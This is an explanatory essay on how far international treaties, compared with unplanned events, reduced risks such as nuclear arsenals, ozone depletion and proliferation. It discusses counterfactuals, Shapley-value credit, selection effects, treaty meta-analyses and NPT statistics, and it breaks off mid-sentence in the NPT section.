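# How Much International Agreements Reduce Risk, Compared with Unplanned Events

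## What does it mean to say that an agreement, or an event, reduced a risk?

Governments have negotiated agreements to limit many dangers that cross borders, including nuclear war, biological and chemical weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer and climate change. Two of these efforts coincided with steep falls, one in nuclear warheads and the other in the use of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, regularly updated). World consumption of CFCs fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996, according to the Union of International Associations.

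In both cases, a treaty and some large unplanned events came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each reduced the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties as the Cold War ended and the Soviet state fell apart. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and while chemical companies were looking for substitutes. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control for the smaller arsenals. Sceptics can point to the unplanned events instead. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into an agreement about a newer danger, such as advanced AI, has to judge who is right. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about what it means for a treaty or an event to reduce a risk.

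### The world without the agreement

An agreement is a commitment that states negotiate with one another. A legally binding agreement is a treaty, and a non-binding one is usually a declaration or an accord. An unplanned event is a change that the negotiation in question did not bring about, such as an election, a recession or an explosion. Academics call this an "exogenous event". It may be unplanned only from the negotiators' point of view, since engineers plan inventions and plotters plan coups.

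The counterfactual effect of an agreement or event is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in the essay *Shapley values*, defines an agent's counterfactual effect as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent.

Nobody can observe the world in which the agreement or event did not happen, but political scientists still rely on it. Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, noted that scholars of international relations routinely judge causal claims by referring to a case where the supposed cause is absent, and that the status of this method was unclear.

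The estimated effect of an agreement depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without it. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a public explainer from the US agency NOAA, compares the real course of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine with a world that has no Montreal Protocol. In that world, emissions grow by 3% every year after 1987, chlorine and bromine reach nearly ten times their 1980 level by the mid-2050s, and harmful ultraviolet radiation at the ground roughly doubles. Scientists can check the chemistry in such a model against measurements, but the 3% growth rate is an assumption that companies, governments and consumers would have gone on using more of these chemicals for decades. Someone who thinks many of them would have stopped anyway will estimate a much smaller effect for the treaty, even using the same chemistry.

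Attempts to score treaties run into the same trouble. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz scored treaty systems from 0 to 1 by placing actual policy between two reference points: what states would have done without the system, and what would have been best for all of them together. (A treaty system is a treaty with its institutions, amendments and inspections; academics call it a "regime".) They tried the method on two European treaties about air pollution that drifts across borders. In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) reviewed a later version of the method and liked the concept, but thought the problem of how to fix either reference point was still unsolved.

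### Compliance, behaviour and risk

People who disagree about whether a treaty "worked" may be using different measures of success. There are at least three in common use.

The simplest measure is compliance, meaning that the parties keep their commitments. On its own it shows little. A state that promises only to continue what it already does will comply perfectly, so a treaty that attracts only such states (a selection effect) will have full compliance and no effect. A treaty can also change a country's behaviour a great deal even though the country breaches it. Suppose a hypothetical treaty requires a country to halve its emissions, and the country cuts them by a third when it would otherwise have raised them by a fifth. *How compliance understates effectiveness* (2014), an article on international law, therefore defines effectiveness as whether the law changed a state's behaviour, not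 whether the state obeyed.

Compliance deserves some attention. *Varieties of effectiveness what matters* lists it first among several senses of effectiveness, because rules that people generally neither apply nor obey are not in force. Scholars can describe Roman law in detail, for example, but it binds nobody today.

A better measure is the change in behaviour, such as warheads dismantled, factories closed or tonnes of a chemical not produced, compared with what states would have done without the treaty. Measuring this takes more than the parties' own reports, which can miss undisclosed production. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had been banned worldwide since 2010, but scientists announced in 2018 that emissions had risen after 2012. UNEP's *CFC-11*, from the ozone secretariat of the UN Environment Programme, reports the conclusion of the treaty's technical experts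 that declared production could not explain the rise, and that someone had probably made between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes without disclosing it between 2007 and 2019. World production at its peak, in the late 1980s, was about 400,000 tonnes a year. Researchers traced a large part of the extra emissions to eastern China, where emissions fell substantially between 2017 and 2019.

People ultimately care about the risk itself, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Risk can fall long after behaviour changes. By NOAA's figures, emissions of ozone-depleting substances from human activity fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. But the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone peaked in 1998 and will not return to their 1980 level until about 2066, because the gases take decades to leave the atmosphere and old foam and equipment still leak them.

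The link between warhead counts and the risk of nuclear war is even looser. That risk also depends on alert levels, command systems and politics, so nobody can work it out from the number of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 warheads are on high alert today, ready for use on short notice, and they object to comparing today's totals with those of the 1950s because modern forces are "vastly more capable". The world has about a sixth of the warheads it had in 1986, but that doesn't mean it has a sixth of the risk, and nobody knows what the right fraction is.

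Scholars of environmental treaties make similar distinctions. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness*, which compares the ozone and climate treaty systems, uses the labels "output", "outcome" and "impact". In this literature, these usually mean the rules that governments adopt, the conduct that follows and the state of the environment. Kütting, in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, examined the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme against pollution in the Mediterranean, and criticised research that judges such arrangements by their political benefits but not their environmental ones. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, found that after some thirty years of study there were still substantial differences of opinion about how far these treaty systems solve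 the problems that led states to create them.

### What an unplanned event can do

Most of the relevant events are of four kinds. A change of government can bring in leaders who no longer want a weapon. An economic shift, such as a recession, can make a dangerous activity unaffordable. A technological shift can make a safer alternative cheap. An accident or crisis, such as the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear reactor in 1986, can frighten people into acting. Some events are of more than one kind, as the Soviet collapse was both a change of government and an economic shift. The kinds also differ in how long their effects last. The activity may resume when a recession ends, whereas a cheap substitute tends to stay cheap. The fear that follows an accident or crisis lowers the risk only if people act on it, often while the memory is fresh.

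How such an event affects the credit an agreement deserves depends on how the two are connected. Sometimes the event removes the danger by itself. If a cheap substitute would have ended production with or without a treaty, the treaty's counterfactual effect is close to zero, however well everyone complied.

Sometimes an event makes an agreement possible, as when a new government signs a treaty that its predecessor refused for years. Both then caused the reduction in risk, because it would not have happened if either had been missing.

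Sometimes the event results partly from the agreement. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific work and invention on alternatives to ozone-depleting substances. The treaty therefore partly caused the technological shift that might seem to have made it easy. Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone, to avoid mistaking a general boom in chemical research for an effect of the treaty. Her result goes against the game-theory prediction that states reach agreements only when the costs to them are low.

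If she is right, the substitutes were not fully independent of the treaty. Without it, there would have been fewer of them, or they would have come later, so subtracting their whole value from the treaty's effect understates that effect. The substitutes also influenced the treaty. The 1987 text required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. As the science firmed up and substitutes became available, governments agreed in 1990 on a full phase-out in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for CFCs to 1996.

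### Why credit has no single division

Suppose a danger measures 100 points on some scale of risk (all figures here are invented). Countries may or may not reach an agreement about it, and an unplanned event may or may not happen, so there are four possible cases.

| Points of risk removed (invented) | Event does not occur | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement | 10 | 70 |

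The agreement reduces the risk by 10 points if the event does not occur, and by 30 points, the difference between 70 and 40, if it does. The event reduces the risk by 40 points without the agreement and by 60 with it. Together they reduce it by 70 points, which is 20 more than the 50 they would remove if their separate effects added up. This could happen if, for example, the event is a change of government and the new leaders carry out in full a treaty that the old ones would have honoured only in part.

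Now suppose both happened, and someone asks what share of the 70 points was due to the treaty. The counterfactual test attributes 30 points to the treaty and 60 to the event. Those add up to 90, so the test counts at least 20 points twice.

The usual fix is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a contributor adds across every possible order of arrival. If the agreement comes first, it adds 10 points and the event then adds 60. If the event comes first, it adds 40 and the agreement then adds 30. The average is 20 for the agreement and 50 for the event, which add up to the total of 70. Sempere prefers this method to the plain counterfactual wherever several parties contribute to a result. According to EA Forum's *Shapley values*, its attractions are that the shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, and the order in which people actually joined makes no difference.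 *Shapley values an introductory example* works through a three-player card game and gives the main advantage as not counting anyone's contribution twice.

Averaging the two orders gives the treaty and the event half each of the 20 points that are removed only when both occur. This equal split is a convention. Someone could accept every figure in the table and still argue that the treaty deserves all 20 points, because its negotiators worked for the result, or none, because it achieved so little without the event. If the effects had simply added up, so that both together removed 50 points, this disagreement could not arise, because the treaty's share would be 10 and the event's 40 in either order.

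The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in his 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of a single outcome. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can count each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick.

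Scientists often try to get around this problem by studying many cases and measuring how much of the variation among them is associated with each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer then depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose ten dangers all behave as the invented table describes. If the event occurs in nine of them, the agreement lowers the risk by 28 points on average. If it occurs in only one, the average is 12 points. The agreement works the same way in both samples, but a researcher with only one sample could easily mistake its average for a general fact about treaties.

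### Past credit and the value of more effort

Even if we agreed on how much of the past reduction in risk to credit to treaties, that share would be a poor guide to what to do next. Lewontin's essay starts from a similar error in genetics, the belief that a highly heritable trait must resist treatment. Genes can account for all the variation in a trait in a population, and a simple change in the environment can still alter that trait completely. He noted that inborn errors of metabolism would otherwise be incurable, and they are not. In the same way, treaties may account for little of the risk reduction so far, and the next one may still do a lot. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that if past treaties reduced risk a lot, the next one will too.

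A strategist needs to know the marginal value of further effort, meaning how much a little more work would reduce risk, given what other people are doing and how likely the relevant events are. In the invented example, suppose the event occurs with probability *p* and the agreement does not change *p*. The agreement then reduces risk by 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p* points in expectation. That is 12 points at *p* = 0.1 and 20 points at *p* = 0.5. The agreement's averaged share is also 20 points, so anyone who plans with that figure is in effect assuming that the event has an even chance of happening, whether or not there is reason to think so.

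Effort also usually just raises the chance of an agreement. If another year of diplomacy would raise the probability of success by five percentage points, and *p* is 0.1, the year is worth 0.6 points, and the strategist has to compare that with what else the same people could do in that year.

Averaged shares are useful, for instance, when partners in a joint project want to divide the credit without claiming more than the total. But they can mislead someone choosing between projects. Suppose one treaty would remove 30 points of risk and is almost certain to pass no matter who works on it, while another would remove only 10 and will fail unless one more team of negotiators joins. The team may well get more credit for working on the 30-point treaty, but it will reduce more risk by working on the 10-point one.

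## Can the effect of treaties be measured, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing states that joined it with states that stayed out, or the same states before and after they joined. These comparisons are hard to interpret because states don't join treaties at random. Governments decide which treaties to write, how demanding to make them and whether to sign, and whatever leads a government to sign may also lead it to behave well without the treaty.

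### Why high compliance proves little

States keep most of their treaty commitments, even though few treaties carry a serious penalty for breaking them. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, took this as good news. Critics called them the managerial school because they saw a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. They argued that states that break a treaty rarely mean to cheat, and that breaches usually happen because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial assistance, and more openness about what each party is doing.

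Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break, so a high compliance rate may only show that they negotiated easy treaties. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding, finds equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an under-rehearsed orchestra can play easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

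A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues used a simple model of a trade treaty to show why depth should matter. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can agree to cut them. Each gains if both cut, but gains more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get larger. Only the threat that a cheated country will go back to high tariffs for a while deters cheating. With the payoffs they assumed, a threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut. A cut of about 37% needs a threat of permanent retaliation, and deeper cuts can't be sustained.

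The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but the same logic applies wherever each side would like to cheat while the others comply. It doesn't apply to treaties that only coordinate behavior, such as rules for handling emergencies at sea, because nobody gains by breaking them.

Some Cold War arms treaties fit this account well. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II, in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms look like counterexamples, because they required much larger cuts and had no penalties for breach. Downs and colleagues doubted that these treaties were as deep as they seemed, because the baseline was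 the past behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That answer is weakest for the intermediate-range treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it dissolved.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, measured the link between depth and enforcement. He and his colleagues read the texts of fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten named a specific sanction or procedure, and five were too vague to classify. The researchers then scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

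Downs called the depth score "admittedly crude". Its main flaw is that it can count any change in behaviour between the signing and recent accounts of the agreement's impact, even if the agreement did not cause it. An agreement can therefore look deep because a cheap substitute appeared soon after the signing. The correlation also does not show the direction of cause. States may need the threat of penalties before they dare to promise much, or they may accept penalties readily once they know that compliance will be easy, in which case the penalties do little.

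Outright cheating is better evidence against the managerial school. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. The battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced and carried eighteen-inch guns instead of sixteen-inch ones. Ambiguous treaty language can't explain violations like these. Governments also broke the rules of the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), mostly because domestic industries demanded protection. When governments deepened the trade rules in the early 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators close to automatic, whereas a losing country could previously veto the ruling against it.

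Enforcement may matter even when punishment is rare. As Downs pointed out, a threat that works never has to be carried out, so we can learn almost nothing about how much the threat of sanctions matters by counting the sanctions imposed.

Downs and colleagues thought that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more international cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They still recommended working on enforcement, because policymakers know far more about writing penalties into treaties than about changing prices or ideas. Someone could therefore accept their argument for enforcement while believing that unplanned events have produced most of the cooperation.

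### The selection effect in numbers

Comparing the behaviour of members with that of non-members seems like an obvious improvement on counting breaches. But the gap between the two groups mixes two things:

observed gap = true effect on joiners + difference that would have existed anyway

The difference that would have existed anyway is the selection effect. Researchers can see only the observed gap.

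Suppose there are 200 states, 100 careful and 100 careless (all figures are invented). Careful states behave badly in 10% of years and careless ones in 60%, and a new treaty doesn't change either rate. Joining is easy for careful states, so 75 of them join, along with 25 careless ones.

| | Careful states | Careless states | Years with bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 75 | 25 | 22.5% |
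| Stayed out | 25 | 75 | 47.5% |

The members behave badly 25 percentage points less often than the non-members, but the treaty caused none of that difference. All of it comes from selection, so the formula gives −25 = 0 + (−25).

Selection can also hide a treaty's benefit. Suppose careless states are more likely to join, perhaps because signing brings them aid or praise, so that 75 careless and 25 careful states join. Suppose too that the treaty cuts its members' bad behaviour by 15 points. Members then behave badly in 32.5% of years and non-members in 22.5%. The treaty appears to have made things 10 points worse because the difference in which states joined adds 25 points to the gap, more than the 15 points the treaty removes.

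Comparing each state with its own past controls for lasting differences between careful and careless states, but not for changes that happen around the time a state joins a treaty. If a new government takes office, ends a bad practice and signs the treaty against it in the same year, the whole improvement looks like an effect of the treaty in a before-and-after comparison. Unplanned events distort the statistics this way because they can change a state's behaviour and its willingness to sign at once.

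### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Political scientists have argued about how to separate the two parts of the gap for Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund. A country that accepts this article promises not to restrict current-account payments, which cover everyday international transactions such as buying imports. Countries accepted it at different times, so researchers can compare countries that had accepted it with those that had not in the same year.

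In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein replied that the article mostly attracts countries that were going to keep their payments open anyway, and does little to constrain them. Her statistical method estimates together which countries sign and which restrict payments. If countries that sign unexpectedly also restrict payments less than expected, the method attributes this to a hidden motive, such as a government's determination to open its economy, and removes it from the estimated effect of signing. She estimated that effect at about 13 percentage points.

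Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that treaties can both screen and constrain governments. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort, and breaking it later damages a government's reputation, so governments that don't intend to comply usually stay out. This screening also makes the promise credible. A government that signed sincerely may still want to restrict payments in a later recession, and its earlier promise may hold it back. They added that some countries lift their restrictions before signing to be sure they can comply, so a study that starts measuring at signing can miss part of the treaty's effect.

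Simmons and Hopkins also examined why von Stein's estimate fell from 27 to 13 points. Her correction for selection, meant to account for hidden motives, explained only a small part of the drop. When they removed it and kept her other modelling choices, the estimate for a country one year past its last restriction rose from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Much of the rest came from how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons had used a smooth curve, while von Stein had used two yes-or-no variables. When Simmons and Hopkins put those two variables into the original model, it gave about 12 points. Both choices are reasonable, so the data alone do not settle which estimate is right.

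Simmons and Hopkins then made a new estimate by matching each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They looked at six-year windows, covering the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They had 66 windows with a signing and 1,634 without, but most of those without were useless for comparison. They estimated that the average signatory had a 43% chance of signing in its window, compared with 2% in the average window without a signing. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings. They also matched countries on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the GATT. They estimated that signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and by 24.2 points the year after.

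The second figure is close to Simmons's original one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which easily includes von Stein's 13. Matching also assumes that no important hidden difference remains between the paired countries, which was the point in dispute. Still, the evidence makes a zero effect look unlikely. Even on the smallest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins considered, a country one year past its last restriction had a 24% chance of bringing restrictions back if it had not signed and an 11% chance if it had. If those estimates are right, von Stein's phrase "little constraining power" seems to understate the effect.

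### Outcomes that a treaty should not affect

One way to check a method is to try it where the right answer is already known. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, did this with the methods that researchers use to estimate treaty effects. They took published studies of outcomes such as torture, civil war, labour laws and infant mortality, and added membership of the GATT or WTO as a possible cause. A trade treaty should have little to do with most of these outcomes. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5% of the tests should show an effect by chance, but 33% of the 94 tests did.

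Some of those results may be real. The rate was highest, at 67%, for outcomes in the domestic economy, and it was 56% for international economic outcomes such as IMF loans. Joining a trade treaty could plausibly affect either. For example, the researchers count as false the result that membership raises tax revenue, but tariffs are taxes, so the treaty could well change revenue. The 66 tests on politics and violence are a safer guide because a real effect is harder to imagine there. The rate in those tests was still 21%, about four times what it should be.

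The same researchers also simulated 100 countries over 30 years, with a treaty whose true effect they had set to zero, and added hidden influences on both joining and behaving well. In the mildest case, where the hidden influence was a yearly shift that all countries shared, a simple regression wrongly found a significant effect in 76% of 1,000 runs. The rate was 84% when each country was compared only with its own past, and 85% with matching. The rates are this high partly because the simulated world contains little besides the selection problem, so they don't carry over directly to real studies. It is still worrying that the more sophisticated methods did worse than the simple one. A correction that removes one kind of hidden difference can increase the bias from another.

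Robustness checks may not help either. A standard test measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence joining to overturn a result. The tax result held even with a hidden factor that multiplied the odds of joining by ten. But a factor of three was enough to overturn the finding that strict WTO entry terms increase trade, which the researchers consider true.

Article VIII may still have had an effect, but a statistically significant result from one study that compares countries in the usual ways is weak evidence that a treaty worked.

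### What the 2022 meta-analysis found

The largest attempt to combine such studies appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues gathered every quantitative evaluation they could find of treaties among more than two countries. They screened about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies, according to an interview with one of them in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. Only about 82 of those reported their results in enough detail to pool statistically in a meta-analysis. The studies covered 53 treaties.

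Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with poorer human rights practices, no improvement in health and more child labour.

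Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature within negotiators' control that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies and human rights bodies did not. Effects also seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew.

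Unexpectedly, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than studies that started from a later legal stage. Hoffman writes that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty came into force. The researchers think treaties work mainly through socialisation, in which governments absorb shared expectations while negotiating and signing, and much less through legal obligation.

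The analysis is stronger because the researchers had published a plan in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which lists policy domain, enforcement and the number of parties among the comparisons they intended to make. That makes it less likely that they tried many comparisons and reported the ones that worked. The failure to find effects in most categories is also notable given what the placebo test showed. If well-behaved states are the ones that join, selection should make treaties look better than they are.

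This argument doesn't work for human rights, because selection may run the other way. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Their membership would make even a harmless treaty look harmful, as in the invented case where the careless states join.

### How far to trust the pooled results

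The trade result has the opposite weakness. Among the studies of social and civil liberties outcomes, two of the largest intended effects came from the GATT, which appeared to reduce child labour and ease migration to new member countries. Those effects may be real, but Chaudoin and colleagues used GATT membership as a placebo and found "effects" on economic outcomes more often than on any other kind. Some of the trade treaties' apparent success is therefore probably spurious too.

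Pooling also hides the size of the effects. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and infant deaths, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z of 4, while an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 20 has a Z of 1. A high Z therefore means that the effect is clearly distinguishable from zero, but it may still be small. Z-statistics also tend to rise with the amount of data. Studies of trade often use pairs of countries, and 190 countries make nearly 18,000 pairs, so these studies can detect effects that a study of 190 national human rights records would miss.

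Coverage is a bigger problem for a strategist concerned with weapons. Few of the studies concern security treaties, and the review left out treaties between two countries. It therefore excluded SALT, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the main candidates for having reduced the largest arsenals. The exclusion was sensible because a treaty with two members offers no group of similar states to compare, but it means that the finding on security does not cover these treaties.

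A treaty that nearly everyone has joined also lacks a comparison group. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Researchers can still compare early joiners with late ones, but they can't observe a world in which no state joined. Estimates for the Non-Proliferation Treaty have the same problem, while in the Kyoto climate treaty only industrialised states took on targets. Researchers can instead follow the whole world over time and check whether the trend changed when the treaty was introduced. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for cigarette consumption. This method avoids bias from which states choose to join, but the estimate also includes the effects of any other changes at about the same time.

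The summary's title is also stronger than its evidence, because failing to find a measurable effect does not show that there is none. In the Article VIII estimates, for example, the 95% interval for the reduction in restrictions in the year of signing ran from −0.7 to 35.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, a strict reader would report no significant effect, but the best estimate was a reduction of almost 18 points, and the data were compatible with twice that. Poirier and Hoffman do write that many treaties have either failed or have "been insufficiently studied with rigorous methods", and for most of the 53 treaties nobody can yet tell which.

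### What the findings say about designing a treaty

The enforcement finding is worth taking seriously because it agrees with what Downs and colleagues predicted in 1996 and comes from a different kind of evidence. But states choose which treaties to give enforcement measures, just as they choose which treaties to join. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a fair comparison between treaties must account for the problems they address. Treaties on some problems are easier to enforce. A country that breaks a trade treaty can lose access to its partners' markets, but a country that keeps polluting still benefits from the air that other countries have cleaned. Downs thought that environmental treaties could get around this by linking compliance to something else a state wants, such as trade, but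 that isn't always possible.

Some scholars doubt that more coercion is always better. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan point to studies of private contracts in which the threat of outside penalties seems to reduce the parties' own willingness to cooperate, and explore whether the same happens between states. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 article on the World Health Organization's new pandemic agreement, cites research finding that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with "soft" international law, which has no hard penalties. That may be true, but high compliance alone doesn't show that the rules changed anything.

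The finding about signing has at least two explanations besides socialisation. Governments often sign when political will is fresh, for example soon after an election or a crisis, so the signature may coincide with a change that was already happening. Alternatively, as Simmons and Hopkins argued, states may change their behaviour early to be ready, and a study that measures change from ratification then treats the improved behaviour as the baseline. The first explanation would mean that studies overestimate the treaty's effect at signing, and the second that they underestimate its effect later. The pooled data can't distinguish the two, so it would be rash to conclude that ratification doesn't matter.

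Smaller forums may do better because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Small groups also tend to consist of states that already agree. The economic organisations that did well mostly negotiate economic treaties, so this finding partly overlaps with the one about trade.

Downs offers some independent support. Among his fifty environmental agreements, he compared fourteen that began with broad membership, soft commitments and no strong enforcement with seven that began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement and admitted others later. The median small-start agreement had achieved significantly more, even after he controlled for size, and nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The small-start agreements had also increased their membership by an average of 308%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only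 seven small-start agreements and uses the same crude measure of depth, but it counts against the worry that strong penalties at the start must keep a treaty small.

The clearest evidence on enforcement may come from oil pollution by tankers, a single problem whose rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, international treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Downs and colleagues, summarizing Mitchell's research, stress that ports could now detain a ship or turn it away if it lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine.

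The industry, the ocean and the temptation to cheat stayed much the same, so selection and the nature of the problem don't easily explain the change. Inspectors in port can see a ballast tank, but they rarely catch a ship discharging oil at night in open water. The new rule made cheating easier to detect and raised the penalty for it, and the penalty would have been useless without the inspection. A meta-analysis that scores transparency and enforcement as separate features can easily miss their combined effect.

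## Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept countries from building nuclear weapons?

The pooled studies contain little about security treaties, but there is separate research on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and its main purpose is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Four countries had them in 1963, when President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay by Bressler for the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from this gap between forecast and outcome. The gap doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, and nobody knows how many of those countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty.

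### The bargain and how it could work

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and all others. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022). Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Argentina, which stayed out for decades, called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Still, more than 190 states have joined. India, Israel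 and Pakistan never did, and North Korea left.

The treaty requires more of some members than of others. Iceland never wanted nuclear weapons, so it promises only to continue without them, while a state with a nuclear-armed enemy may be giving up its best defence.

The NPT contains no penalties, so it has to work by influencing what governments know and expect. Inspectors check that a state's declared nuclear material stays in civilian use. A government that wants a bomb must either divert inspected material or build a second, secret supply, which is slower and more expensive.

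Inspections also give a country's rivals information. A government that suspects its neighbour of building a bomb may start its own programme as insurance, but it has less reason to do so if inspectors believably report that the neighbour is keeping its promise.

Cheating also becomes riskier, because a state that inspectors catch before it has a weapon may face sanctions or an air strike that it cannot yet deter.

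The last mechanism is domestic lock-in. Companies and officials who run nuclear power plants often depend on foreign fuel and technology, so they have a reason to oppose a weapons programme that would cut off their supply. This is probably the weakest of the four mechanisms, since few countries have a large industry with a stake in NPT membership.

### Three kinds of member

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of Bressler's essay for CSIS, describes three kinds of country that might join the treaty. Some never wanted the bomb, and joined because membership brought civilian technology and required them to give up nothing they wanted. The treaty has no effect on their weapons plans. Others wanted the bomb but joined because allies pressed them to or because they feared becoming outcasts, and inspections and the threat of punishment then held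 them back. A third group joined under leaders whose successors regretted it. The new leaders might like to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to every government able to stop them.

Nobody can sort the members into these groups from the data, because a country that wants the bomb has good reason to act as if it doesn't, and one with no interest in it may still attract suspicion. If most members never wanted the bomb, the NPT's excellent record of compliance is mostly a selection effect.

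### What the statistics show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used data on states from 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They first estimated how likely a state was to ratify the NPT, as a stand-in for how willing it already was to go without nuclear weapons. This builds on earlier work in which Lupu inferred governments' attitudes to treaty commitments from the other treaties they had ratified. Fuhrmann and Lupu then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that looked very similar, including in their estimated likelihood of joining.

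They put the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, nearly a sixfold difference. Over ten years, the chance of at least one year of pursuit is

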